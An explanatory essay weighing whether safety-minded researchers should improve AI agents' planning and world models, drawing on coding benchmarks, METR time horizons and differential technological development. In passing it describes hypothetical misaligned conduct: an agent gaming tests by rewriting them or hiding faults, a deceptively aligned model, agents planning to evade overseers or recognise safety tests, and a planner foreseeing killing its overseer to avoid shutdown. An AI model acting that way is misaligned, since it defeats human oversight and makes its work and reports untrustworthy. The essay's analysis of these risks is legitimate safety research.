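# Whether safety-motivated researchers should advance agent planning and world modeling

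## What agent planning and world models are, and why improving them is disputed

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, observing the results, and choosing its next action accordingly. Most agents people now use are language-model agents, which run a language model in a loop so that it can issue commands and see the results, rather than only produce text. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by comparing the expected results of different sequences before acting. This requires predicting what an action will do, and researchers call whatever makes the prediction a world model, whether it is a separate component or knowledge inside the language model.

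People who work on the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether they should help improve agents' planning or world modeling. The same foresight that lets an agent avoid accidents also lets it carry out a long, harmful plan.

### How an agent fixes a bug

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding example to compare agents with and without foresight. A programmer gives an agent a code repository with 242 automated tests, one of which fails. The failing test points to parse(), a function that reads dates.

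An agent's scaffold is the code and prompts that give its language model tools, memory and a procedure to follow. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), a study of automated program repair, describes the usual procedure as a loop of inspecting the code, proposing a patch, running tests and revising. For example, to fix a failing test, the model requests a file, and the scaffold opens it and adds the contents to the model's input. The model writes out some reasoning, then an edit that changes what parse() returns. The scaffold applies the edit and runs the failing test, which now passes, and the agent submits its work. But three other parts of the program call parse() and relied on the old output, so a test that used to pass now fails. A record of earlier steps would not have helped, because it holds only what has already happened.

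A more careful agent would run all 242 tests, see the damage and try again. That is good enough for many bugs, but it works less well when a mistake is hard to reverse. Ge and colleagues point out that a bad edit can corrupt a repository before any test detects the problem. An agent that sends emails or deletes records can rely even less on trial and error.

The easiest remedy is a written plan. Before changing the code, the model writes down a few steps, such as finding parse(), listing everything that calls it, making the change, and running the whole test suite. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) measured the effect of planning on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A mid-sized open model resolved 42.8% of them with no plan, 48.2% when it first wrote its own plan of at most eight steps, and 57.8% with a plan from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper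 attributes the whole gain to the quality of the plan, but this is probably an overstatement, because the planning phase also allowed up to 500 extra turns of exploring the code. Plans from Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable planner, helped less than Sonnet's, with 54.2% to 56.0% of issues resolved.

A single plan may be bad, so search generates several candidates and compares them. For the date bug, candidate A changes the output of parse() and candidate B adds a default value. The agent could try each in a separate copy of the repository and keep the one that passes the tests. This requires a full attempt per candidate and a copy of the environment to experiment on, which is available for code but for few other tasks.

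A world model lets the agent compare the candidates without running them. In the worked example, the agent predicts that edit A will make the target test pass but break the callers, and that edit B will pass all 242 tests. It applies B and runs the full suite, which passes as predicted.

Agents can also search and predict more than one step ahead. RAP, an earlier method described in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), uses one language model both to propose steps and to predict where they lead. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and mostly explores the branches that have scored best so far. The same paper tests agents that keep their world model as a Python program, which people can read, run and check.

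Ge and colleagues' system looks only one action ahead. Before each action, the model writes a one-line summary of the situation, a forecast of the result, and a label for whether the forecast is reliable. Training then compares the forecast with what happened. When the trained agent predicts failure or labels its forecast unreliable, it drafts three alternatives, ranks them all by their forecasts, and executes only the best. For the smallest model tested, this generated 1.31 times as much text as a single attempt, compared with 4.42 times for a method that makes four full attempts.

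The gains are moderate. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest version resolved 57.2% of issues, compared with 51.0% for an agent with matched training but no forecasts. This version's accuracy at forecasting test results rose from 44% to 69% over training. Ranking alternatives at run time added only 0.6 points more, so nearly all the benefit at that size came from training the model to predict.

Ge and colleagues also prove a bound that connects prediction to choice. Let $p_k$ be the true distribution of outcomes for candidate $k$, let $q_k$ be the agent's forecast, and let $\delta_k$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far a forecast lies from the truth. Let $u$ be a score that rates each outcome between 0 and $U$. An agent that picks the candidate with the best forecast score, instead of the candidate that is truly best, loses at most

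$$U\left(\sqrt{\delta_{\text{best}}/2} + \sqrt{\delta_{\text{chosen}}/2}\right).$$

As the forecasts improve, this ceiling on the loss comes down. The bound holds for any score $u$, whatever it rewards.

Forecast accuracy only sets an upper limit on how well an agent can plan, and average accuracy can mislead. *Software World Models* (2026) trained a coding agent to predict how its changes would affect other software that depends on the repository. The trained agent left fewer of those downstream services broken, but the quality of its decisions also depended on where its forecasts were wrong and what kind of errors they contained. For example, a forecast that is right about 241 of 242 tests is of little use if the one it gets wrong checks the payment system.

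### Planning in the scaffold and planning in the model

Some planning comes from the scaffold. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Plan Mode in which the model must produce a plan before it edits anything. By contrast, mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines, has no planning phase. Planning can also come from the model itself, which can learn in training how to divide up the work, when to stop exploring and start editing, and what to do after a failure.

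Fine-tuning can move planning from a separate step into the model itself. Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned their open model on 576 successful runs that each began with a plan. The model then resolved 52.8% of issues with no planning step, ten points more than before fine-tuning. When it wrote its own plan first, it resolved 55.8%, nearly matching its earlier result with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

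Their method teaches by example. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, can have a similar effect. In *SkillScaffold* (2026), models received written advice on tasks they were failing during reinforcement learning, then later attempted the same tasks without it. Their success rates without the advice rose by 16.6 to 65.0 points across four benchmarks. The extra training would presumably have produced some of that rise anyway.

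Learned planning probably dominates in the strongest models in 2026, but this is hard to establish because frontier developers, the companies that train them, keep most details of their training private. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the recent gains in coding and mathematics. The popular coding scaffolds share much the same simple loop. But the choice of scaffold still matters. One open model in the tests by Thangarajah and colleagues resolved 49.7% of issues under the scaffold OpenHands and 20.4% under mini-swe-agent. The balance between the two kinds of planning matters for safety because a person can open and edit a plan that the scaffold requires, while learned planning may leave no such document.

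### How long a task agents can complete

The most widely cited measure of agents' progress is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes half the time. To find it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators estimate how long an expert needs for each task, usually by paying experts to do it. They then run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success on a task of length $t$:

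$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length $t$ at which that chance is one half.

In November 2026, after adding much longer tasks to the suite, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The 2025 paper had found a doubling time of about seven months, or a little over threefold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying an account in The Information, says recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Even close observers have underestimated this growth. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour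 time horizon by the end of the year, and by March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

A horizon of ten hours describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes a person, and not how long an agent works unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and experienced staff would often be quicker.

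The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That uncertainty matters for the new suite because, as Faisal notes, most of its human times are estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

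A computer can check the answers to all these tasks. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, which takes judgment, its staff considered none of the results useful.

### The dilemma

Foresight that lets an agent avoid harm also lets it carry out a harmful plan. The agent in the bug example predicted which edits would pass all 242 tests and used the prediction to protect the program. Under a different instruction, the same prediction would help it choose an edit that hides a fault from all of those tests. Similarly, better forecasts tighten the bound that Ge and colleagues proved equally, whether the score rewards working software or sabotage.

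A fuller version appears in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, in which a reviewer for the grant-maker comments on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power. The reviewer treats planning as running internal simulations, which are most useful when they capture much of the world. In medicine or war, for example, a planner ought to predict that an action would kill someone. But developers may have little control over which facts a simulation leaves out. It could be very hard to build an autonomous weapon that predicts everything relevant to its mission but cannot predict that killing its overseer would prevent a shutdown.

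This argument is about what a planner can foresee, but a planner that foresees harm need not choose it. Carlsmith goes further, arguing that a wide range of goals would give a capable planner reason to seek power. The reviewer found this the least convincing part of his report, and thinks developers may have to build systems that "can figure out how to seize power but choose not to". Carlsmith wanted his definition of dangerous systems to exclude those that generate plans without using them to pursue objectives. Misuse is a simpler worry, because it requires only a person who gives a capable planner a bad goal.

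Four positions have formed in response, and they differ partly over differential technological development, the idea of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that raise it. One is that safety-motivated researchers should stay out of planning and world modeling, because their work would lead to dangerous systems sooner. Another is that they should advance readable planners, agents whose plans appear in a form that people can inspect and that actually determines what the agent does. A third is that they should build world models that predict but do not act, and leave the decisions to people. The fourth is that they should measure what agents can do without trying to improve them, so that developers and governments learn of a dangerous ability before anyone uses it.

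## How differential technological development judges a research project

Differential technological development starts from the view that people can seldom stop a useful technology but can often change when it arrives. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that it is probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be fully effective. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons, so that defences are better if the weapons arrive.

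Someone applying differential technological development would ask whether a project brings safeguards forward by more than it brings the dangers forward. They wouldn't expect to prevent agents that plan, because companies already sell them.

Bostrom wrote about technologies, but a research paper often contributes only an idea. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended his principle to ideas and called it differential intellectual progress. The research group Convergence Analysis quotes their definition as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted work on safety, including its philosophical problems, to outpace work on capability, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe.

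### What kind of technology a planner could be

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the principle into a way for governments and funders to find policy options, which they would then assess more broadly. They renamed the principle in the published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024). They describe three kinds of technology that reduce risk: safety, defensive and substitute. Their co-author Anders Sandberg gives examples of each in *Differential Technology Development*. A planner could be any of the three.

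Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture modifies power plants, and permissive action links add locks to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. A planner would be a safety technology if the agent had to submit its plan and a person or program could reject it before the agent acted. According to Sandberg, the US military resented the nuclear locks and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros, which would have defeated their purpose. A written plan would be similarly ineffective if nobody read it.

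Defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing its source. For example, new encryption methods can protect secrets from quantum computers. A planner could be defensive if it helped a security team predict an attacker's next moves, but the attacker could use the same planner. Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it helped offence and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it.

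Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. A planner that writes out its plans in readable form could replace the hidden planning that an agent learns in training. Similarly, a world model that only predicts could replace an agent for people who mainly want advice. But people will switch only if the substitute is good enough. Few developers will choose a readable planner that completes fewer tasks than its rivals, and making it competitive means improving planning, which is what worries people who think safety-motivated researchers should stay out of this work.

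### Foreseeing effects and changing the timing

The approach is useful only if people can foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg thinks foresight is easiest when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when progress is incremental, or when the technology spreads slowly. Planning partly fits this description. Its defining feature is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, and agents have improved in increments that METR can measure. But software spreads quickly, and Sandberg warns that the approach suits general-purpose technologies badly because their effects are unpredictable and mix good with bad. Planning also has both good and bad effects.

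Sandberg expects extra effort to affect timing most in fields that few people study, and he considers unglamorous work a good sign. Frontier developers already work hard on planning, so an outside researcher probably changes its timing less than that of a neglected subject such as plan inspection. This weakens both the case for planning research and the case against it, because a project that barely changes the timing does little good or harm.

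### The safety-capabilities balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) apply the same principle to individual papers in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They note that a more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also act more destructively. A method that makes a model safer only by making it more capable therefore has an unclear effect on total risk.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with three models on a graph of safety against general capabilities. Model A is the starting point, model B is safer but no more capable, and model C is both safer and more capable. Suppose, for example, that agent A completes 50 of 100 coding tasks and damages other software in 20. Agent B also completes 50 but does damage in only 10, while agent C completes 70 and does damage in 10. A paper that reported only the damage would make B and C look equally good. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider B the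 clearer improvement. C's 20 extra tasks are what they call a capabilities externality, an increase in general capability caused by research done for safety.

Under differential technological development, a safety paper should report how much its method improves both a safety measure and indicators of general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. For a coding agent, a natural capability indicator would be the share of SWE-bench Verified issues it resolves. With both results, researchers can show that they improved safety relative to capability, and the most cautious should aim for almost no gain in general capability.

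Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide a questionnaire for authors. One question asks whether the work improves or facilitates any of the listed general capabilities, which include prediction, planning and sequential decision making. The answer would have to be yes for almost any paper on planning or world models. Another question asks how the work might hasten dangerous AI. One sample answer, for *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether agents behave morally, discloses that the project sped up text generation in a widely used software library so that the experiments would finish in reasonable time. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not count this as advancing capabilities, because other tools already offered similar speedups.

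They write that a better world model makes an agent more generally capable but can also make it less likely to cause unintended consequences. A system that plans further ahead can achieve harder goals, but might also act more prudently and avoid irreversible actions. They offer both points as possibilities and cite no experiments for them. An agent improved in these ways would resemble model C. For example, Ge and colleagues' agent resolved more issues after learning to forecast, which is a gain in capability regardless of its effect on safety.

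Researchers can sometimes choose a part of a problem that advances general capabilities less. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right). They recommend working on honesty and calibration because greater accuracy clearly advances general capabilities. In planning, the same reasoning would favour teaching an agent to recognise when its forecasts are unreliable over making all its forecasts better.

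### Which areas of safety research spill over most

Governments face a similar problem when they consider working with a rival on AI safety, because the work might also advance dangerous capabilities. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess this danger in four areas:

- **Protocols**, such as common standards for reporting AI incidents, carry little risk because they mostly write down what everyone involved already knows.
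- **Verification** usually confirms a claim about a system, such as how much computing power its training used, and so is unlikely to make the system more capable. One exception is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof and could reveal properties of a system that its developers did not know about.
- **Infrastructure** is riskier, because software for safety experiments can also serve capability research. So much of this software already exists, however, that one more package may add little.
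- **Evaluations** measure a system without improving it, but developers may treat a difficult test as a target. They can also reuse elicitation techniques, which get a model to show its full ability. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the instruction built in.

Bucknall and colleagues also consider other dangers, such as leaks of sensitive information. They judge cooperation to be easier on protocols and verification than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise governments to avoid the latter two. They do not assess planning or world modeling. By their reasoning, a planning algorithm would probably be at least as risky as infrastructure, because it has so many uses. A tool for inspecting plans looks safer because it resembles the AI monitoring and control systems they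 discuss, and they see little risk in cooperating on tests of those systems.

### A simple accounting rule

A project with a small spillover can be useless if developers ignore its results. Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on inputs designed to fool it. Adversarial training does well on their test because it reduces ordinary accuracy. But it requires more compute, and most image classifiers in practical use are trained without it. Conversely, a project with a large spillover could be worthwhile if it removed enough risk.

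The essay *Safety regulators* lists several ways people have tried to make differential technological development more precise, such as comparing rates of progress or the amounts of work remaining. For a single project, a simple rule can weigh adoption against acceleration:

$$\text{net effect} = (p \times r) - (d \times h)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that developers adopt the method, and $r$ is the risk removed if they do. The project brings dangerous AI forward by $d$ days, and $h$ is the risk added by each lost day of preparation. Both $r$ and $d$ are differences from what would have happened without the project. If a company would have published the same algorithm a week later, the project can have sped things up by at most about a week.

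There is no reliable figure for $h$, but in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that superhuman AI would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it had arrived in 2022, and that safety researchers need about 50 years to remove nearly all of that risk. Each year of delay would then reduce the risk by about one percentage point, or roughly 27 chances in a million per day. McAleese stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

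The table below applies the rule to three projects, with $h$ rounded to 30. All the other inputs are invented. Each risk is the chance of a catastrophe, in parts per million.

| Project | Chance of adoption ($p$) | Risk removed if adopted ($r$) | Days of acceleration ($d$) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning algorithm | 60% | 50 | 4 | 30 − 120 = −90 |
| Plan-inspection tool | 10% | 400 | 0.5 | 40 − 15 = +25 |
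| Calibration method | 50% | 100 | 1 | 50 − 30 = +20 |

The planning algorithm has a negative net effect because it would speed up dangerous AI. Developers would probably adopt it because it makes their agents better, but the same improvement causes the acceleration. Even if adoption were certain, the net effect would be −70. At 60% adoption, the algorithm would break even only if it caused no more than one day of acceleration.

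For the plan-inspection tool, the chance of adoption matters most. The tool removes a lot of risk if developers use it, but using it takes effort and does not help their agents complete more tasks. If the chance of adoption fell from 10% to 3%, the project would do slightly more harm than good.

Whether the calibration method is worth pursuing depends on how much risk it removes. Customers want agents that can predict their own errors, so adoption is fairly likely. If the main danger is accidents, better calibration could prevent many of them. It may do little against agents with bad goals, since they would also benefit from predicting which of their plans are likely to fail. The project breaks even when $r$ is 60.

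The rule is crude because it treats every day of acceleration as equally harmful, although losing a day just before dangerous AI arrives may matter more than losing one now. It also covers only catastrophic risk. Convergence Analysis points out that an action can reduce such risk and still be a bad idea if it does too much harm in other ways, for example by delaying a very useful technology that is only slightly risky.

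### When nobody knows whether a technology will help

A more basic objection is that people may be unable to tell in advance whether a technology will do more good or harm. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, so Ufimtsev published it. American engineers translated it and used it in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can influence a technology most when it is new, which is also when they know least about it.

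Sandberg replies that some cases are fairly obvious. For example, solar power is roughly good and a new long-lived environmental poison is roughly bad. Agent planning is much less clear.

Even the sign of $h$ is disputable. In the paper that introduced differential technological development, Bostrom named superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, among the technologies most worth promoting. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that getting it early would reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. If he was right, bringing advanced AI forward could be a benefit, and $h$ would be negative.

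In McAleese's comparison, natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add only about 0.0001 percentage points of existential risk per year, far too little to justify hurrying. But if all the other risks that a safe superintelligence could prevent, including engineered pandemics, totaled more than about one percentage point per year, delay would do more harm than good.

A negative $h$ would reverse the ranking in the table. At −30, the planning algorithm would be the best project, with a net effect of +150, compared with +80 for the calibration method and +55 for the inspection tool. The inspection tool is worthwhile whenever $h$ is below 80, but the planning algorithm only when $h$ is below 7.5. These numbers are invented, but the less a project speeds up AI, the less its value depends on whether faster progress is good or bad.

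## The case for staying out of planning research

The case for staying out rests on four claims. Better planning makes an AI system more capable at almost everything. Planning ability is important in many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Companies already pay for better planning. Researchers can make progress on other safety problems without improving planning. Someone who accepts all four claims would expect a safety researcher to do little good by building better planners, and perhaps some harm.

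Conjecture, an AI safety company, states the wider view most bluntly in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should consider it "obviously bad" to speed up public progress towards AGI. Unaligned AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people but does not pursue what its makers intended. Conjecture allows exceptions only when the case for them is overwhelming.

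### Why planning in particular

Hendrycks and Mazeika list planning among general capabilities. An agent that learns to compare sequences of actions while fixing software can probably use the same skill to run a warehouse or break into a network, and researchers would find it hard to publish a search algorithm that worked only for harmless goals.

"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" lists eight speculative hazards, and planning matters directly in about half of them. Power helps with most goals, so an agent that can foresee this has reason to acquire it. Deceiving people requires predicting what they will believe. A system with a faulty objective does more damage if it can find more elaborate ways to satisfy that objective. Military users also want systems that can plan. The other hazards, such as people losing skills that they hand over to machines, depend less on how well an AI plans. So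 planning is central to accounts in which people lose control of an agent, but not to every account of catastrophe.

Planning research is also commercially crowded. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, cites figures that attribute 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI investment. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to choose problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and think general capabilities are obviously not neglected.

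Crowding also limits the harm that a planning paper can do. But *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026), an essay against improving even the abilities most useful for safety research, points out that it is hard to believe at the same time that a project will make real progress, that it overlaps with capability research, and that companies have already found everything easy in that area. If a small team can really improve planning, it has found something the companies missed.

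Conjecture adds that progress compounds, so a slight push now could bring dangerous AI much closer. A commenter under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* replied that exponential growth does not work this way. Suppose capability $C$ grows at the rate $dC/dt = kC$. A method that raises $C$ by a fraction $\varepsilon$ then brings every later milestone forward by

$$\frac{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}{k},$$

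however early the method appears. If capability doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, a 1% gain would save about a day and a half.

Early gains do matter more if growth is faster than exponential, as it might be once AI systems do most AI research. In a simple model of such growth, $dC/dt = kC^2$, the time left before capability $C$ grows without limit is $1/(kC)$, so a 1% gain in capability shortens that time by about 1%, or 18 days if five years remain. Ngo does not expect such runaway growth, but notes that many safety researchers now take it seriously.

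Some safety work doesn't need a better planner. Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example of work without spillover is anomaly detection, which warns operators when a system meets something unfamiliar or behaves oddly. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy. For agents, *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* suggests making models less able to recognise a safety test, so that they behave in tests as they would in use.

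### Arguments for doing capability work anyway

Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Kaj Sotala defended this view in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* (2022). Sotala had given up AI strategy research because too much depended on what AGI would look like. Language models gave safety researchers something concrete to study. For example, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, confidently made up answers, a simple behavior related to deception.

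Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that advancing capabilities for this purpose is not reliably good for safety. They also think it is unnecessary, because researchers can already work on many important and neglected problems.

A commenter on Sotala's essay illustrated the trade-off with two hypothetical schedules. In the first, safety researchers have ten years but can access the technology behind AGI only in the last two. In the second, they have six years with access throughout. If a year without access is worth a fraction $w$ of a year with it, the first schedule is worth $8w + 2$ and the second is worth 6, so the first is better whenever $w$ is more than one half. Language-model agents already exist, so researchers who study planning now gain much less from hurrying than they would have a decade ago.

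Building more capable agents may not teach researchers much. Another commenter compared most AI experiments to trying a new engine design and learning only that it runs better than expected. Engineers need sensors inside the engine to find out why. Similarly, a planning paper that reports only a higher score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't explain why the agent improved.

Sotala also feared that delay would lead to a sudden burst of progress later. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* applies this argument to hardware, where a late AGI could abruptly exploit an overhang of computing power. A commenter on Conjecture's post thought that using up an overhang early is clearly good only if someone else is almost certain to use it up anyway and doing it early doesn't attract extra investment or ideas. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress in algorithms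 would reduce the hardware overhang. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase the hardware supply.

Hendrycks and Mazeika question the argument that a team with good motives should race to build advanced AI first. They doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead. Even if one could, spending more on safety might reduce risk further.

Ngo's history of the field supports their doubts. Dario Amodei led the scaling of GPT-3 at OpenAI, arguing in part that stronger models would help safety research. He now runs a competitor, Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and persuaded colleagues there to take large language models seriously. Each company then had to worry about the others. Ngo thinks Amodei's push to get OpenAI ahead helped create the problem that Anthropic is now racing to solve.

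The closest case to agent planning in Ngo's account is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that browsed the web. Several safety-motivated researchers worked on it, and one justification was that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Ngo, who was at OpenAI at the time, understands that much of ChatGPT's code came from WebGPT. ChatGPT's launch then drew many billions of dollars into AI.

People disagree about how much the safety researchers contributed to that. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo answers that people preferred a model trained with human feedback to one with over 100 times as many parameters. But he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

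Hendrycks and Mazeika think safety researchers can rely on the rest of the field to supply the capabilities they want to study. Some may feel they cannot wait, but Hendrycks and Mazeika were largely right about planning, since anyone can now study a commercial coding agent that makes plans. Outsiders usually can't see how its developer trained it to plan, but publishing another planner would not change that.

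### A published method cannot be withdrawn

Nobody can withdraw a planning method once other developers have read it, and the least careful of them can use it as easily as the most careful. One commenter on Sotala's essay considered private capability research much less of a problem for this reason. But secrecy is difficult. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that even vague details can be enough for others to reproduce a technique.

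Safety features spread less easily than capabilities. Suppose a team publishes a planner that searches through possible actions and keeps a log for a human supervisor. A careless developer can copy the search and leave out the logging, gaining the capability without the safety benefit.

A harmful method also becomes public if even one team publishes it. Conjecture warns that when any group can advance capabilities without the others' agreement, more groups will do so than is ideal. Suppose ten teams independently discover a harmful planning method, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If one team resolves never to publish, the chance falls only to 87%.

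Abstaining works much better as a shared norm than as a private choice. Ngo recommends that researchers act as if they were also choosing for many other people, partly because others will copy them.

Even a shared norm delays progress only until someone outside it publishes. Conjecture cites the technique of getting models to think step by step, which for a few years was little known outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon. Conjecture believes this limited awareness slowed progress drastically, but does not measure the effect.

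### Is "capabilities" too coarse a category?

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Ngo argued that alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AI systems, not of research. One project can change both. Planning research includes new search algorithms, collections of examples, methods for recognising bad forecasts and tools for reading plans. There is no reason to expect the same spillover from each.

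A critic of *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, who works on making models better at philosophy, gives the example of Ainu, a language with few living speakers. One of those speakers could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them much better at debating ethics in general. Similarly, examples of which hospital equipment is safe to unplug might improve an agent's forecasts in hospitals and almost nowhere else.

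The essay answers that techniques developed for a narrow purpose can still spread. For example, training on logic problems has improved models on unrelated mathematics tests. The critic agrees that techniques usually generalise, but capability researchers have told the critic that training on one type of task typically does not carry over far at smaller scales. If they are right, there is a much stronger case for abstaining from work on a new search algorithm than from work on a set of hospital examples.

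Narrow abilities can also be more dangerous than general ones. The critic worries more about abilities that would help an AI take control but that companies have little reason to develop, such as finding flaws in its safeguards. A method for training an agent to plan ways to evade its overseers might not change its score on SWE-bench Verified at all, yet it would be one of the worst planning methods to publish.

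### Who would design agents instead

If safety-motivated researchers leave the field, people who care less about safety will decide how agents plan. Hendrycks and Mazeika's own paper contains good evidence for this objection. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense that estimates about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. The designers of many early Internet protocols gave little thought to security, which still causes problems today.

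But researchers can influence an agent's design without improving its planning. They can limit its permissions, divide a dangerous task so that no single agent can complete it, or make monitoring cheaper. They could do all of this for planners that companies have already built.

People who advance a safer design also have little control over what others do with it. Ngo recalls people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, so speeding them up would be good for safety. Safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then helped scale up language models and added reinforcement learning to them. Ngo suspects many were rationalising work they wanted to do anyway, but concedes the argument may have been reasonable at the time. Language models may still have been the safer route.

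### Does the argument rule out too much?

Most experimental safety research makes AI more useful in some way. An agent that no longer cheats on its tasks is safer, but also a better assistant for capability research. Even a project that doesn't improve capabilities could give companies false confidence and lead them to release a system earlier. If any such side effect disqualified a project, safety researchers would have little left to do except theory.

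Neither Hendrycks and Mazeika nor Conjecture goes that far. Hendrycks and Mazeika mainly want safety to improve relative to capability, and they want to guard against false confidence. Conjecture wants a higher standard of evidence because capability work brings money, publications and prestige, which make it easy to find a justification for doing it. A commenter objected that many safety researchers feel the opposite pressure, since their peers admire safety work and they dislike contributing to a danger. A company that sells agents probably has different incentives from a university safety group.

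*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026) argues that companies already fund safety work that protects their business, so outsiders who do similar work usually change little. Customers want agents whose plans succeed, so companies will pay for most of the research needed to build them. This is another good reason to work on something else, even if outside planning research speeds up nothing, but it does not apply to a planner whose safety benefits customers will not pay for.

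## The case for advancing planners that humans can read

A planner whose reasoning people can follow could be safer than what companies would otherwise build, even if customers would not pay extra for it. Paul Christiano makes this argument for language-model agents in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He thinks a readable agent built around a modest model is safer than an equally capable larger model that does more of its reasoning out of sight. In terms of differential technological development, the readable agent is a substitute technology.

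### Why a readable agent could be safer

Christiano's example is AutoGPT, an open-source language-model agent from 2023. After a user typed a goal in plain English, the program had the model divide it into smaller goals, choose actions and judge whether they had worked, all in text the user could read.

A procedure like this improves the same model's performance, as Thangarajah and colleagues found when their open model wrote a plan before fixing software. A developer who wants a more capable agent could therefore add a planning step or train a stronger model. Christiano would prefer the planning step because he ties the risk of deceptive alignment to the complexity of the model that training optimises as a whole. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, which a weaker model is less likely to manage.

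Human approval of each step also matters. An agent trained only on results learns whatever earns a good score, so a coding agent might rewrite a failing test instead of fixing the bug, which is called reward hacking. AutoGPT had no score to exploit, because at each step the model proposed something that a person who understood the goal would probably approve. Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before reward hacking became serious. But a commenter on the post pointed out that approval can become a score too. If a second model rates the proposals, an agent under pressure to get them accepted may exploit that model's mistakes.

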